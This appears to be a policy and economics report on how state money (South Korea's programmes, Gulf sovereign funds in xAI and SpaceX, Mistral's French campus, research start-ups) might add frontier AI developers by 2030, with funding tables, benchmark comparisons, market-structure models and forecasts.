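South Korea's government launched its programme in June 2025 as a competition, with a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading models (Nam, 2026). It chose five teams from 15 applicants and planned to eliminate all but two. The Korea Times (2025) put state support at around 200 billion won ($136 million) as the first stage ended. Kan and colleagues put the total budget at about $350 million, which would cover about three days of Anthropic's current spending on computing. In the first round the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100 chips for the teams and spent about $45 million on training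 data. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only the start-up Upstage accepted.

After Naver's disqualification, the government added Motif Technologies to the programme, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees that had raised $17 million. Motif trained its 314-billion-parameter model, Motif 3, from scratch on 768 Nvidia B200 chips. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing, including experiments, cost about $15 million.

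The table's scores all date from August 2026, when Artificial Analysis was using an earlier version of its index, so they are not comparable with K2 Horizon's 31. The Korean scores come from The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026), the Claude score from Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), and the two Chinese scores from Willison (2026).

| Model | Developer | Score | Share of the top score |
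|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Anthropic (US) | 63 | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 53 | 84% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba (China) | 52 | 83% |
| Motif 3 | Motif (South Korea) | 47 | 75% |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage (South Korea) | 37 | 59% |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom (South Korea) | 35 | 56% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research (South Korea) | 31 | 49% |

The target of 95 percent would have required about 60 points. Motif 3 fell well short of that but beat the best American open-weight models, Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Too few parameters did not hold the Korean models back, since Alibaba's model has only 27 billion, less than a tenth as many as Motif 3. SK Telecom (2025) reports that it had trained a 519-billion-parameter model by December 2025.

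The government then eliminated Motif. Benchmarks made up 40 percent of the score, expert reviews 35 percent and user tests 25 percent. Motif finished with 65.8 points out of 100, behind third-placed LG with 69.0 (Kim 2026). Motif's ten-point lead on the Intelligence Index added little to its score, because only 4 points separated the best and worst teams on benchmarks.

Kan and colleagues call the decision baffling. The user tests were not blind, so people may have favoured famous companies, and the experts scored vague qualities such as "future plans". The programme was meant to find the best domestic developer, but it stopped supporting Motif, which had the best benchmark scores. The government could reply that a model can do well on benchmarks and still be awkward to use. Kan and colleagues think Motif may have to leave South Korea to find money and computing power. A Gulf government would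 also have difficulty choosing whom to fund, even if it had enough money.

The Korean results suggest that a skilled team can get fairly close to the frontier with very little money. Motif beat rivals backed by some of the country's richest companies, so talent and focus seem to matter more than capital up to that level. But the companies in the programme told the science ministry that competing at the frontier would require pooled resources and a much larger investment.

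Abu Dhabi, which has plenty of capital but few local engineers, has reached about the same level. K2 Horizon and Motif 3 both do better than the leading American open-weight models and worse than GLM-5.2. Neither state has yet given one developer both a large budget and a large pool of engineers.

### Is the gap shrinking?

Converting these scores into months requires some guesswork. The top score on version 5 of the index rose from 50 at the start of September to 65 by mid-November, or about six points a month. If the leaders had improved equally fast before September, they would have reached K2 Horizon's 31 points in late May. K2 Horizon would then have been about three months behind when it came out in September and a little over six months in early December. If the leaders had improved half as fast before September, the lag would have been about six months in September and nine in December.

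The slower pace is probably more accurate, because the autumn's releases were unusually strong. Evidence from South Korea also fits a longer lag. In January 2026, after an earlier revision of the index, the leading models scored 50 or below. Motif 3 scored 47 in July, roughly level with the leaders of the previous winter, which implies a lag of up to eight months. The lag would be shorter if Artificial Analysis made the tests harder between January and July, because a score of 47 would then represent a better model.

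K2 Horizon misses the six-month limit today on either estimate, though it may have met it at release. A model's lag grows by about a month every month until its developer releases a better one. A programme that produces one large model a year would therefore drop out of the count between releases, even if each new model were only three months behind at release.

Abu Dhabi seems to be catching up. MBZUAI described K2-V2, the base of K2 Think V2, as better than Qwen2.5-72B and close to Qwen3-235B. Alibaba released those models in September 2024 and April 2025, so IFM was at least nine months behind Alibaba's open-weight models in January 2026. By September, IFM was not far behind GLM-5.2, which was on the market by mid-July, when Artificial Analysis included it in a price comparison. A larger budget and learning by doing may each have contributed to this improvement.

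Korean officials, by contrast, say that the leaders' rapid progress has made their target harder to reach. They say competition entered a new phase in April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected that explanation, arguing that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the programme began and that South Korea lacked a strategy. Han has a point, because a target of 95 percent of the leaders' score was bound to rise as their models improved.

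### What a serious bid would require

South Korea is planning the closest thing to a serious frontier bid by any national programme. The government wants to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a separate frontier project, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors, and 800 billion won would pay for training data. The state would buy shares instead of giving grants, so that the public could share in any profits. Participating companies would have to match the state's investment.

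The money would come from the national budget, not from a wealth fund. The same budget proposal contains about $16 billion for AI, chips and data centres more generally (Stan, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*, 2026). If the National Assembly approves the proposal in December, the government could choose a lead developer as early as February and start work in March 2027 (Ifeng, *South Korea plans 4.7-trillion-won programme to develop frontier AI models from March*, 2026, citing Reuters).

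Earlier estimates in this analysis of the cost of a one-gigawatt developer provide a rough standard for judging such a project:

| | A serious bid | South Korea's frontier project |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $50 billion over four years | $3.5 billion, or about $7 billion with matching private money |
| Computing power | About one gigawatt, or more than a million H100 equivalents | 10,000 Vera Rubin processors, probably under 100,000 H100 equivalents |
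| Hiring | Perhaps 150 senior researchers, many from leading laboratories | No published target |

The figure for South Korea's computing power assumes that one Vera Rubin processor does at most the work of ten H100s. Even at ten, the project would have less than a tenth of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The budget comes to about $290,000 per processor, over three times the typical cost of a Blackwell chip and its share of a data centre, so probably either the budget includes running costs or each "processor" is a unit containing several chips.

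The hiring row draws on Leicht's plan, in which he allows $5–8 million a year for a senior researcher. At that rate, the $1.4 million South Korea offered each team for foreign recruits would pay one person for two to three months.

South Korea could expand its effort quickly. Its companies plan to build 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029, and an eighth of that would be enough for a developer that needs one gigawatt. But Kan and colleagues expect the owners to sell much of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI. Abu Dhabi also has to choose between domestic and foreign developers at its own campus, where OpenAI is due to use the first gigawatt. In both places, reserving most of a large site for a domestic developer would be stronger evidence of a serious attempt to build a frontier developer than releasing another model.

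The Korean project may also struggle to keep a clear purpose. The government intends to continue the original competition alongside it, with more emphasis on industry-specific models. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that the original programme was itself supposed to produce a frontier model (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Other experts questioned whether anyone would still use the industrial models if the frontier project succeeded.

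South Korea's ministry immediately wants a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, which is at least more realistic than matching OpenAI. The best of these Chinese models is only a little over three months behind the leader. If South Korea could match it and keep releasing models at that level, the country would meet the test for 2030 and add a frontier developer without any money from a sovereign wealth fund.

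## State money in newer private developers

Neither Abu Dhabi nor South Korea has yet put both a large budget and many engineers behind one developer. A private company founded by experienced researchers already has the engineers, so a state that backs it only has to supply money and perhaps a site with electricity. Backing such a company is therefore the most promising way for a state to create a frontier developer. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which now belongs to his rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, is the closest to a success so far.

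### Who paid for xAI

Sovereign wealth funds were late to invest in xAI. Fortune (2024) listed mostly American venture and asset-management firms in the company's Series B round of May 2024. The Saudi investors in that round were Prince Alwaleed bin Talal and his company, Kingdom Holding. QIA, MGX and the Oman Investment Authority joined the Series C that December (xAI, 2024; Nagraj, 2024).

xAI's later rounds were larger. Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported a round that included QIA, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) covered the Series E, which included QIA and MGX. HUMAIN invested $3 billion in the Series E shortly before SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026.

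SpaceX then listed on the stock market in June. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 556 million shares at an expected $135 each. Gulf funds placed billions in orders, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026).

| Date | Deal | Money raised | State investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | xAI, Series B | $6 billion | None named |
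| December 2024 | xAI, Series C | $6 billion | QIA, MGX, Oman Investment Authority |
| September 2025 | xAI, reported round | Over $10 billion | QIA |
| January 2026 | xAI, Series E | $20 billion | QIA, MGX, HUMAIN ($3 billion) |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, stock-market listing | $75 billion | PIF and Kuwait's fund each ordered $1–5 billion of shares; QIA also ordered |

The September round may have been an early part of the Series E, which had been in preparation for months, so adding the two could count some money twice. The listing figures are orders, and the funds may have received far fewer shares than they ordered. MGX has also invested in SpaceX since the listing, according to Varghese.

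These investments gave the Gulf investors almost no control. HUMAIN calls itself a significant minority shareholder, but EnterpriseAM values its converted holding at up to $4 billion, or roughly 0.2 percent of SpaceX at the $1.75 trillion valuation the company hoped for. The other Gulf stakes were too small to require disclosure by SpaceX, according to Semafor's *Gulf's SpaceX investors could be set for windfall following IPO* (2026). Musk kept about 82 percent of the votes.

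### Did state money make the difference?

xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus, before any sovereign fund appeared among its named investors. It installed 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips and had the whole system running in 122 days, between the Series B and the Series C. By the time the three state funds joined, xAI was already training Grok 3, which went on to pass California's compute threshold. So private money paid for xAI's entry, and state money helped it expand.

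Private investors could probably have paid for much of the expansion too. xAI's Series B, which had no sovereign fund, raised as much as its Series C. The Series E raised $20 billion against a target of $15 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI closes 20 billion dollar funding round*. Without HUMAIN's $3 billion, xAI would still have beaten its target by $2 billion. Neither QIA nor MGX has said how much it invested, but if they put in more than $2 billion between them, the round would have missed its target without the state investors.

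State funds have invested roughly $5–8 billion in xAI, counting HUMAIN's $3 billion and assuming that other state funds supplied 10 to 20 percent of the rest of the Series C and Series E. That would be about a fifth of the $32 billion that xAI raised in its Series B, C and E. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that SpaceX's AI capital spending reached $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $5–8 billion would cover four to six weeks of spending.

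The Gulf money mattered more when xAI received it. SpaceX's AI business, which includes the social network X, lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. It spent $7.7 billion on equipment and buildings that quarter, on revenue of $818 million, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). An independent start-up with these finances would soon have needed another very large round, and a few billion dollars from the Gulf could have determined whether it got one.

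A patient state fund could in theory keep a trailing developer in business, but xAI no longer needed one after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it. SpaceX then replenished its cash by listing on the stock market. Investors ordered more than $250 billion of shares in the listing, including about $100 billion from individuals. Institutions ordered only about twice the shares reserved for them, but SpaceX could still have sold every share without the Gulf funds. Without state capital, xAI would probably still have reached the frontier, perhaps a little later or with fewer chips.

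### Renting Colossus to competitors

Much of the computing power that investors financed now serves other developers. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and its successor, Colossus II, according to a prospectus passage quoted in Willison (2026). The agreements cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to Ifeng's *How strong can Grok 5 really be?* (2026). Google and Reflection AI, one of the research start-ups discussed below, also rent capacity.

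The AI business had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, nearly three times the previous quarter's (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). At the full rate, Anthropic's payments come to $3.75 billion a quarter, or about half of that revenue. They also make up more than a third of the almost $10 billion Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on computing that quarter.

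A state fund that backs a challenger can end up helping the leader. QIA, MGX and HUMAIN bought shares in xAI when it was using its chips to train Grok. xAI now rents out a large part of its computing capacity, and its biggest known customer for that capacity is the developer at the top of the index. The published terms of the three investments did not require xAI to keep the chips for its own models.

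The leases may still help Grok survive, because they bring in money that SpaceX would otherwise have to raise. SpaceX could also take the chips back for a large training run, since either side can end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice. But it would then lose about half of its AI revenue while spending more than $5 billion a month on infrastructure. Prioritizing its own models will become harder as SpaceX relies more on this income.

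### Does xAI still compete at the frontier?

Grok has reached the frontier twice and fallen back each time. Grok 4 ranked first on the Intelligence Index when it came out in July 2025, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. A later version, Grok 4.3, scored only 38. Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August 2026, level with OpenAI's best model and two points below Anthropic's, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026).

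Computing power was only part of the reason for this recovery. When Grok 4.5 did well on coding tasks in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) congratulated both SpaceX and Cursor, the maker of a popular programming tool. SpaceX has since bought Cursor. A company like Cursor knows how programmers work and where models fall short for them, and a state fund can't supply that knowledge by providing money.

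The second fall came in late October, when version 5 of the index introduced harder tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led at its release with 58, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and Grok 4.7 scores 35. SpaceXAI's own *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) shows that the model is weak on a set of long tasks in a computer terminal, which are part of the new index. Grok 4.7 solved 38 percent of them, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 58 percent. Grok 4.7 was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on legal work, with 19.6 percent against 6.7, and fairly close on coding.

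New Grok models are arriving slowly. Musk said on 10 November that Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining, and blamed part of the delay on a rewrite of the software that trains and runs the models, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). He conceded the same day that Grok 4.8 would not beat Claude Opus 5.5. The much larger Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026. Ifeng reports that Musk now expects Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5, perhaps within two or three months.

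SpaceX will therefore soon lose its place among the six frontier developers. That place depends on Grok 4.6 having matched GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released around 10 July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and six months from that release is early January 2027. If Grok 5 arrives by February and beats Opus 5.5, SpaceX will be about four months behind and will count as a frontier developer again, though its record on deadlines is a reason to doubt that. But SpaceX has more computing power than any other developer outside the top few and has caught up before, so it could well be a frontier developer in 2030.

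### Mistral and the French campus

Mistral has a strong research team but is more than six months behind the leader. It has announced a joint venture in France, Campus AI, with MGX and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. The partners plan up to three gigawatts of computing capacity, and Mistral will get priority access, according to Varghese.

This plan addresses Mistral's main disadvantage more directly than buying more shares would. One gigawatt of current chips, a third of the campus, would give Mistral slightly more computing power than Anthropic had at the end of 2025. France is also outside the country groups for which the United States enforces its licence requirement, so the chips would not need the kind of approval that G42 has to keep renewing. Abu Dhabi's money could therefore do more for a new frontier developer in France than at home.

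Mistral would still have to pay for the capacity it has priority access to. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, it would need either far more revenue than a developer in its position usually has or a long series of subsidies. If Mistral can't afford the capacity, the venture can rent it to another company, as SpaceX did. MGX has to earn a return for its outside investors, so it would have good reason to prefer a customer that can pay.

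The full campus would cost about $114–132 billion to build and equip at Epoch AI's prices, more than twice the $49 billion in MGX's first fund. Lenders and future customers would presumably cover most of the cost. A smaller first phase would be enough for Mistral, but it would have to open by about 2029 to leave time to train a model before the end of 2030.

### The research start-ups

Research start-ups, or "neolabs", are young companies founded by well-known researchers to build advanced AI. The investment firm Radical Ventures counts more than 40, which together have raised about $40 billion. That is less than the estimated $50 billion cost of running a single one-gigawatt developer for four years.

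The table covers five of the best-funded newer private developers. Most of its figures come from FutureSearch. The details for Ineffable Intelligence also draw on Sovereign AI (2026), the British government's AI investment fund, and on Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026). The details for AMI Labs come from Middle East AI News' *Yann LeCun’s AMI joins Presight–Shorooq $100m AI fund*.

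| Start-up and founder | Money raised | State capital | Main source of computing | Best released model and index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | About $8 billion | Undisclosed, if any | Nvidia | None |
| Reflection AI (Misha Laskin) | About $4.6 billion | Undisclosed, if any | Lease from SpaceX | Beam 1.0: 30 |
| Thinking Machines (Mira Murati) | Over $2 billion | Undisclosed, if any | Nvidia and Google Cloud | Inkling: about 25 |
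| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | $1.1 billion | Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank; amounts undisclosed | Google Cloud and British public supercomputers | None |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | About $1 billion | Temasek and an Abu Dhabi fund; amounts undisclosed | Undisclosed | No general-purpose language model |

State capital is most visible in the two start-ups with the least money, Ineffable and AMI, but even there it seems to be a small part of the total. The venture firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led Ineffable's round, and five private investors, among them Jeff Bezos's investment company, led AMI's. The Abu Dhabi investor in AMI is a $100 million fund that Presight, an AI company in the G42 group, set up with the investment firm Shorooq. Even the whole fund would have covered less than a tenth of AMI's round. An even split among the fund's first six companies would have given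 each about $17 million, which is under 2 percent of what AMI raised.

Ineffable and AMI are also betting that today's language models are the wrong approach. Silver wants systems that learn by trial and error instead of from human writing, and has hired several former colleagues from Google DeepMind to build them. LeCun is working on "world models", which learn to predict how physical situations change. If either approach works, it may allow a developer to reach the frontier with less money than following Anthropic would take. It may also produce a system that the Intelligence Index can't measure, and the developer would then have to qualify through expert assessment.

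The other three are closer to the existing race, and private companies have provided most of their funding. Nvidia supplied $5 billion of the $8 billion that Safe Superintelligence raised in July 2026. The company has only about 50 staff and plans no product, so outsiders have little evidence of its progress. Reflection has about 230 people and is hiring quickly. Its Beam 1.0 model scored 30 on the index in October, when the fifth-place score was 54. K2 Horizon, from Abu Dhabi's state-backed university, scored about the same, at 31, though the two scores may come from different versions of the index.

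Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, and sells tools to businesses. FutureSearch thinks the company could become a very good business without ever reaching the frontier. For each of the five start-ups, FutureSearch's central forecast for a first frontier model is 2031 or later.

### Chips, cash and who supplies them

Radical Ventures argues that capital is no longer the main constraint on these companies, and as an investor it has little reason to play down the importance of money. Computing usually takes well over half of their spending, and the hard part is securing it several years in advance. Nvidia is therefore the most active strategic investor in the field, ahead of every venture firm.

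Unlike a sovereign fund, Nvidia can offer developers priority access to its chips. Its investment in Safe Superintelligence came with priority access to the new Vera Rubin systems, which the two companies expect to increase the start-up's computing power about tenfold. Nvidia has also agreed to supply Thinking Machines with at least a gigawatt of new systems from early 2027. Google provides cloud capacity to both Thinking Machines and Ineffable.

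But a reservation is worth little to a company that can't pay for it. Thinking Machines has raised a little over $2 billion, which would pay for about three months of a gigawatt of computing capacity at Epoch AI's estimated cost. Reflection's lease from SpaceX costs $150 million a month, so all the money it has raised would last about two and a half years even if it spent nothing on staff. Either side can end that lease with 90 days' notice. Money is therefore still scarce for a company making a serious frontier bid, though Radical may be right about a start-up that needs only a few thousand chips.

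State capital could make the most difference to newer private developers by providing money they couldn't raise elsewhere. A start-up with a proven team and a promised gigawatt would need about $8.5 billion a year for computing. Few venture firms can pay that for a company with almost no revenue, and Nvidia can't finance every customer indefinitely. Mubadala could pay it, judging by what it already invests in AI each year. None of the known state investments in the five start-ups is close to that size, and the largest known state investment in any newer developer is still HUMAIN's $3 billion.

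A state also has fewer conflicting interests than some corporate backers. Google sells computing to start-ups that hope to overtake its own models, and it could decide that it needs the chips itself. Nvidia has no such conflict over models, but it gains from selling chips to everyone and has no reason to care which developer survives. A government that wants a developer in its own country has a reason to keep that developer in business. But it can't make the chips, and in the Gulf it needs American permission to install them.

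### What states ask for in return

HUMAIN's investment in xAI built on an earlier agreement for the two companies to develop more than 500 megawatts of data centres in Saudi Arabia and deploy Grok there. Saudi Arabia gets infrastructure, a large tenant and access to a model. These terms strengthen xAI as a business, but they don't give Saudi engineers a role in training Grok.

The British government wants Ineffable to stay in the UK. Sovereign AI describes the company as "built and anchored in the UK" and offers money, visas and time on the country's largest AI supercomputers. This support could affect the number of frontier developers if it helps Ineffable stay independent. Radical Ventures expects most research start-ups to end up inside a larger company instead of reaching the frontier alone. Google bought DeepMind, another British start-up. A government shareholder might object to a similar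 sale of Ineffable, but Sovereign AI has not announced a veto, and a small stake would not normally carry one.

Other state investors have looser ties to the companies they fund. AMI has an office in Singapore, where Temasek is based, but no published term connects the office to the investment. The Presight–Shorooq fund offers its companies help in selling to governments and access to Presight's computing infrastructure. This support is useful to a young company but far too little to train a frontier model. QIA and Kuwait's fund appear to have asked SpaceX only for shares.

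A developer can easily open local offices and provide access to its models, but these concessions do not improve its chance of reaching the frontier. A state that wanted another competitor would ask for different terms, such as a minimum share of the computing power for the developer's own training or a say over any sale to a rival. Mistral's priority access at Campus AI is the closest example of such terms so far.

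## How many frontier developers to expect by 2030

A state can pay for a new frontier developer, but the number of developers rises only if the market can support one more. Economists have a simple formula for how many firms a market can support.

Suppose customers spend S a year on frontier models, and n similar developers compete by deciding how much to sell (Cournot competition). Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give the resulting price as c ÷ (1 − 1/n), where c is the cost of serving one more unit. With four developers the price is a third above cost, and with ten it is a ninth above. The margin is 1/n of the price, so together the developers keep S/n a year after paying to serve customers, and each one keeps S/n².

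Each developer also pays a fixed cost, F, however much it sells. This covers research, training runs and the return its investors expect. New developers enter as long as S/n² is greater than F, so entry stops when n equals the square root of S/F. The market therefore has to quadruple to support twice as many developers.

The table applies the formula to an illustrative market of $400 billion a year. The starting fixed cost of $25 billion is the half of OpenAI's planned 2026 computing spending that is meant for research and training.

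| Case | Yearly sales | Fixed cost per developer | Developers the market supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $400 billion | $25 billion | 4 |
| Investors give up their return, assumed to be a fifth of the fixed cost | $400 billion | $20 billion | 4 (4.5 before rounding down) |
| The fixed cost falls by 36 percent | $400 billion | $16 billion | 5 |
| The market quadruples and costs stay the same | $1.6 trillion | $25 billion | 8 |
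| The market quadruples and developers spend four times as much | $1.6 trillion | $100 billion | 4 |
| The market quadruples and developers spend six times as much | $1.6 trillion | $150 billion | 3 |

The second and third rows assume that costs fall for every developer, but a state that accepts lower returns lowers them only for its own developer. If it pays for a fifth developer at the starting point, each of the five earns $16 billion a year, $9 billion less than its fixed cost. The state can cover its own developer's loss, but the other four lose the same amount. Unless their owners also accept lower returns, one of them will eventually stop paying for new models, and the number will return to four, with the subsidised developer replacing an existing one.

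The market already has more developers than the formula supports. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion in August. If the whole market is worth $150 billion a year, the formula supports two developers at a fixed cost of $25 billion, but six pass the six-month test. Investors are funding developers based on sales they expect later, Google and Meta can use profits from other businesses, and Moonshot spends far less than the American leaders. Several owners are already accepting losses, much as a state would.

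### When the leaders spend more

The last two rows of the table illustrate an argument from the economist John Sutton's 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. Some fixed costs depend on technology, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. Firms choose others, such as when one spends more on research or advertising to win customers from rivals, who then have to spend more as well. Sutton called these chosen costs endogenous sunk costs, and tested the idea on twenty food and drink markets in six countries.

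Once a market passes a certain size, raising quality earns firms more than it costs, so further growth mostly leads to higher spending instead of more firms. In a numerical example by Ford and Stern, this happens when the market supports about three firms. Solving their equations for a market ten times larger gives 2.7 firms, while the simple formula would give ten. However much larger the market gets, the number stays between 2.6 and three. Etro (2014) also found, in a more general model, that the number of firms first rises and then falls as the market grows.

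The number of firms that survive depends on how much it costs to improve quality. In Ford and Stern's example, doubling quality takes roughly four times the spending. For six firms to survive in a very large market, doubling quality would have to take about 320 times the spending, so that even a rich leader couldn't buy much of an advantage. Quality means what customers will pay for, which benchmarks measure only loosely, so we can't calculate the real multiple from benchmark scores. But developers need large increases in computing for modest improvements, which is a reason to expect more than two or three to survive.

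In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, because training is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. They expected intense competition among less capable models. At the time, GPT-4 had a clear lead. A year later, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, according to their revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they took as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

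Korinek and Vipra still thought that rising costs were quickly reducing the number of developers a market of a given size could support. They linked this to three deals in 2024 in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google absorbed much of Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, by hiring their leaders or in other ways. A growing market can support more developers, but they could not say whether the market or costs would grow faster. They also cited observers who thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. If price competition becomes that fierce again, each developer will earn less than S/n² and the market will support fewer of them.

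Model development is also much less concentrated by developer than by country. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, measures concentration on an index where a monopoly scores 10,000. Developers scored about 490 in 2025, equivalent to some twenty of equal size, though the sample of 164 models that year is much broader than the six-month test allows. The index by country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries of equal size. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models. Chinese and American organisations produced all but 17 of the 164 models in 2025, so other countries have contributed little to the growth in the number of developers.

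### What forecasters expect

The most specific forecasts come from FutureSearch, which estimated when each of six start-ups will first have a frontier model. The previous section covered five of them. Jeff Dean founded the sixth, Discovery Loop, in August 2026, after 27 years at Google, to automate machine-learning research. FutureSearch forecast each start-up separately, then moved the dates later to allow for obstacles that all challengers share.

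The ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The last column is calculated from FutureSearch's dates, assuming that the chance of success rises steadily between the 10th percentile and the median. FutureSearch also published a 25th percentile for Reflection, September 2029, and this method gives almost exactly the same date.

| Start-up | First frontier model | Computing at the end of 2028 (GW) | Total capital raised by the end of 2028 | Implied chance by the end of 2030 |
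|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) | 0.29 (0.06 to 1.09) | $12.5 billion ($8–34 billion) | 45% |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.6) | $7.6 billion ($3–18 billion) | 40% |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) | 0.9 (0.15 to 1.8) | $8.8 billion ($2–25 billion) | 40% |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) | 0.16 (0.025 to 0.75) | $4.5 billion ($1.1–15 billion) | 20% |
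| Discovery Loop | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) | 0.21 (0.01 to 1.15) | $6.5 billion ($0.8–30 billion) | 15% |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) | 0.028 (0.003 to 0.21) | $2.6 billion ($1–9 billion) | 10% |

The chances in the last column add up to an expected 1.7 start-ups, although every median date falls after 2030. That looks high next to the forecasts for computing and capital. The six computing medians add up to 1.7 gigawatts at the end of 2028, less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The capital medians add up to about $43 billion, less than one developer with a gigawatt would cost over four years. The start-ups may have somewhat more to work with, because FutureSearch does not count free or discounted computing as capital. Its dates also mark when a start-up first has a frontier model, and the start-up could have fallen behind again by the end of 2030.

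Epoch AI forecasts the number of models instead of developers. It projects how many notable models a year will use more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run, by extrapolating the size of the largest run, the total number of models and how computing power has been spread among them since 2010. Its middle scenario has 11 such models in 2030. The conservative scenario, in which only one or two developers keep investing at the highest level, has 3, and the aggressive scenario has 56. The scenarios differ so much because the historical trend is weak.

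Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run until 2028. They start from the total computing power available for training each year. If the largest run uses half of that total, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it uses 5 percent, there is room for twenty. The share was 46 percent in 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, and about 10 percent in 2024. They assume it will usually stay towards the lower end because more developers are entering, so their forecast depends partly on growth in the number of developers.

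A factor of ten in computing power is too loose a cutoff for the six-month test. The computing power used to train frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a model trained with a tenth of the leader's is about 18 months behind by that measure. Kumar and Manning also forecast the number of models within a factor of about three of the leader, a lag of roughly nine months. They expect 8 in 2028, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 17. If each developer trains two such models a year, that would mean four developers, with a range of two to eight.

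Forecasting sites have asked about the number of developers directly, but for dates before 2030. The median forecast for Metaculus' *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (2023) was 5.2 with 27 forecasters. By November 2025, with 67 forecasters, the median was 6 and the middle half of the forecast ran from 4.6 to 8.1. Epoch AI listed forecasting the number of developers among the priorities for future work.

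### An estimate for the end of 2030

The next table gives estimates of how many developers state capital will add. The first column of figures is the expected number that reach the frontier by the end of 2030, so 0.3 means roughly a 30 percent chance of one developer. The second is the share of that number that depends on state capital. All of these inputs are judgements.

| Route | Expected number of developers | Share owed to state capital | Developers added by state capital |
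|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf national programmes, mainly Abu Dhabi's | 0.3 | 80% | 0.24 |
| South Korea's frontier project | 0.2 | 0% | 0 |
| Research start-ups | 1.0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Mistral | 0.2 | 40% | 0.08 |
| A pooled project | 0.02 | 20% | Under 0.01 |
| Trailing developers that run short of money but survive | 0.5 | 15% | 0.08 |
| Total | | | 0.50 |

Abu Dhabi has a fairly high chance because K2 Horizon was only about three to six months behind the leaders at release. A well-timed successor could pass the test, even though the leaders will have far more computing power by then. South Korea's project could also succeed, but its budget money does not count as state capital.

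The figure for start-ups is lower than the 1.7 implied by FutureSearch because start-ups will probably have very little computing power. State capital accounts for little of this figure, since its known stakes are small and private investors would probably have replaced most of the money. It accounts for more of the figure for Mistral, which would struggle to find anything comparable to the planned French campus elsewhere. A pooled project would have to start by 2028, and national treasuries would provide most of its money.

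Some newcomers will reach the frontier but then fall back, as Grok did, or be bought by larger companies. If 40 percent of the newcomers have fallen back or been bought by 31 December 2030, their part of the total falls from 0.42 to 0.25. Adding the trailing developers raises it to 0.33.

State-backed developers will also take customers and researchers from other developers, and some of the state money in the leading companies may help them buy rivals. If these effects remove one existing developer for every five that state capital adds, the final figure is 0.26, or about a one-in-four chance of one extra frontier developer.

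The total number of developers depends much more on what happens to the existing companies.

| Group | Expected number at the frontier on 31 December 2030 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 2.8 |
| Meta, Moonshot and SpaceX | 1.8 |
| Established companies outside today's six, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai | 1.2 |
| Newcomers from every route, after dropouts | 1.0 |
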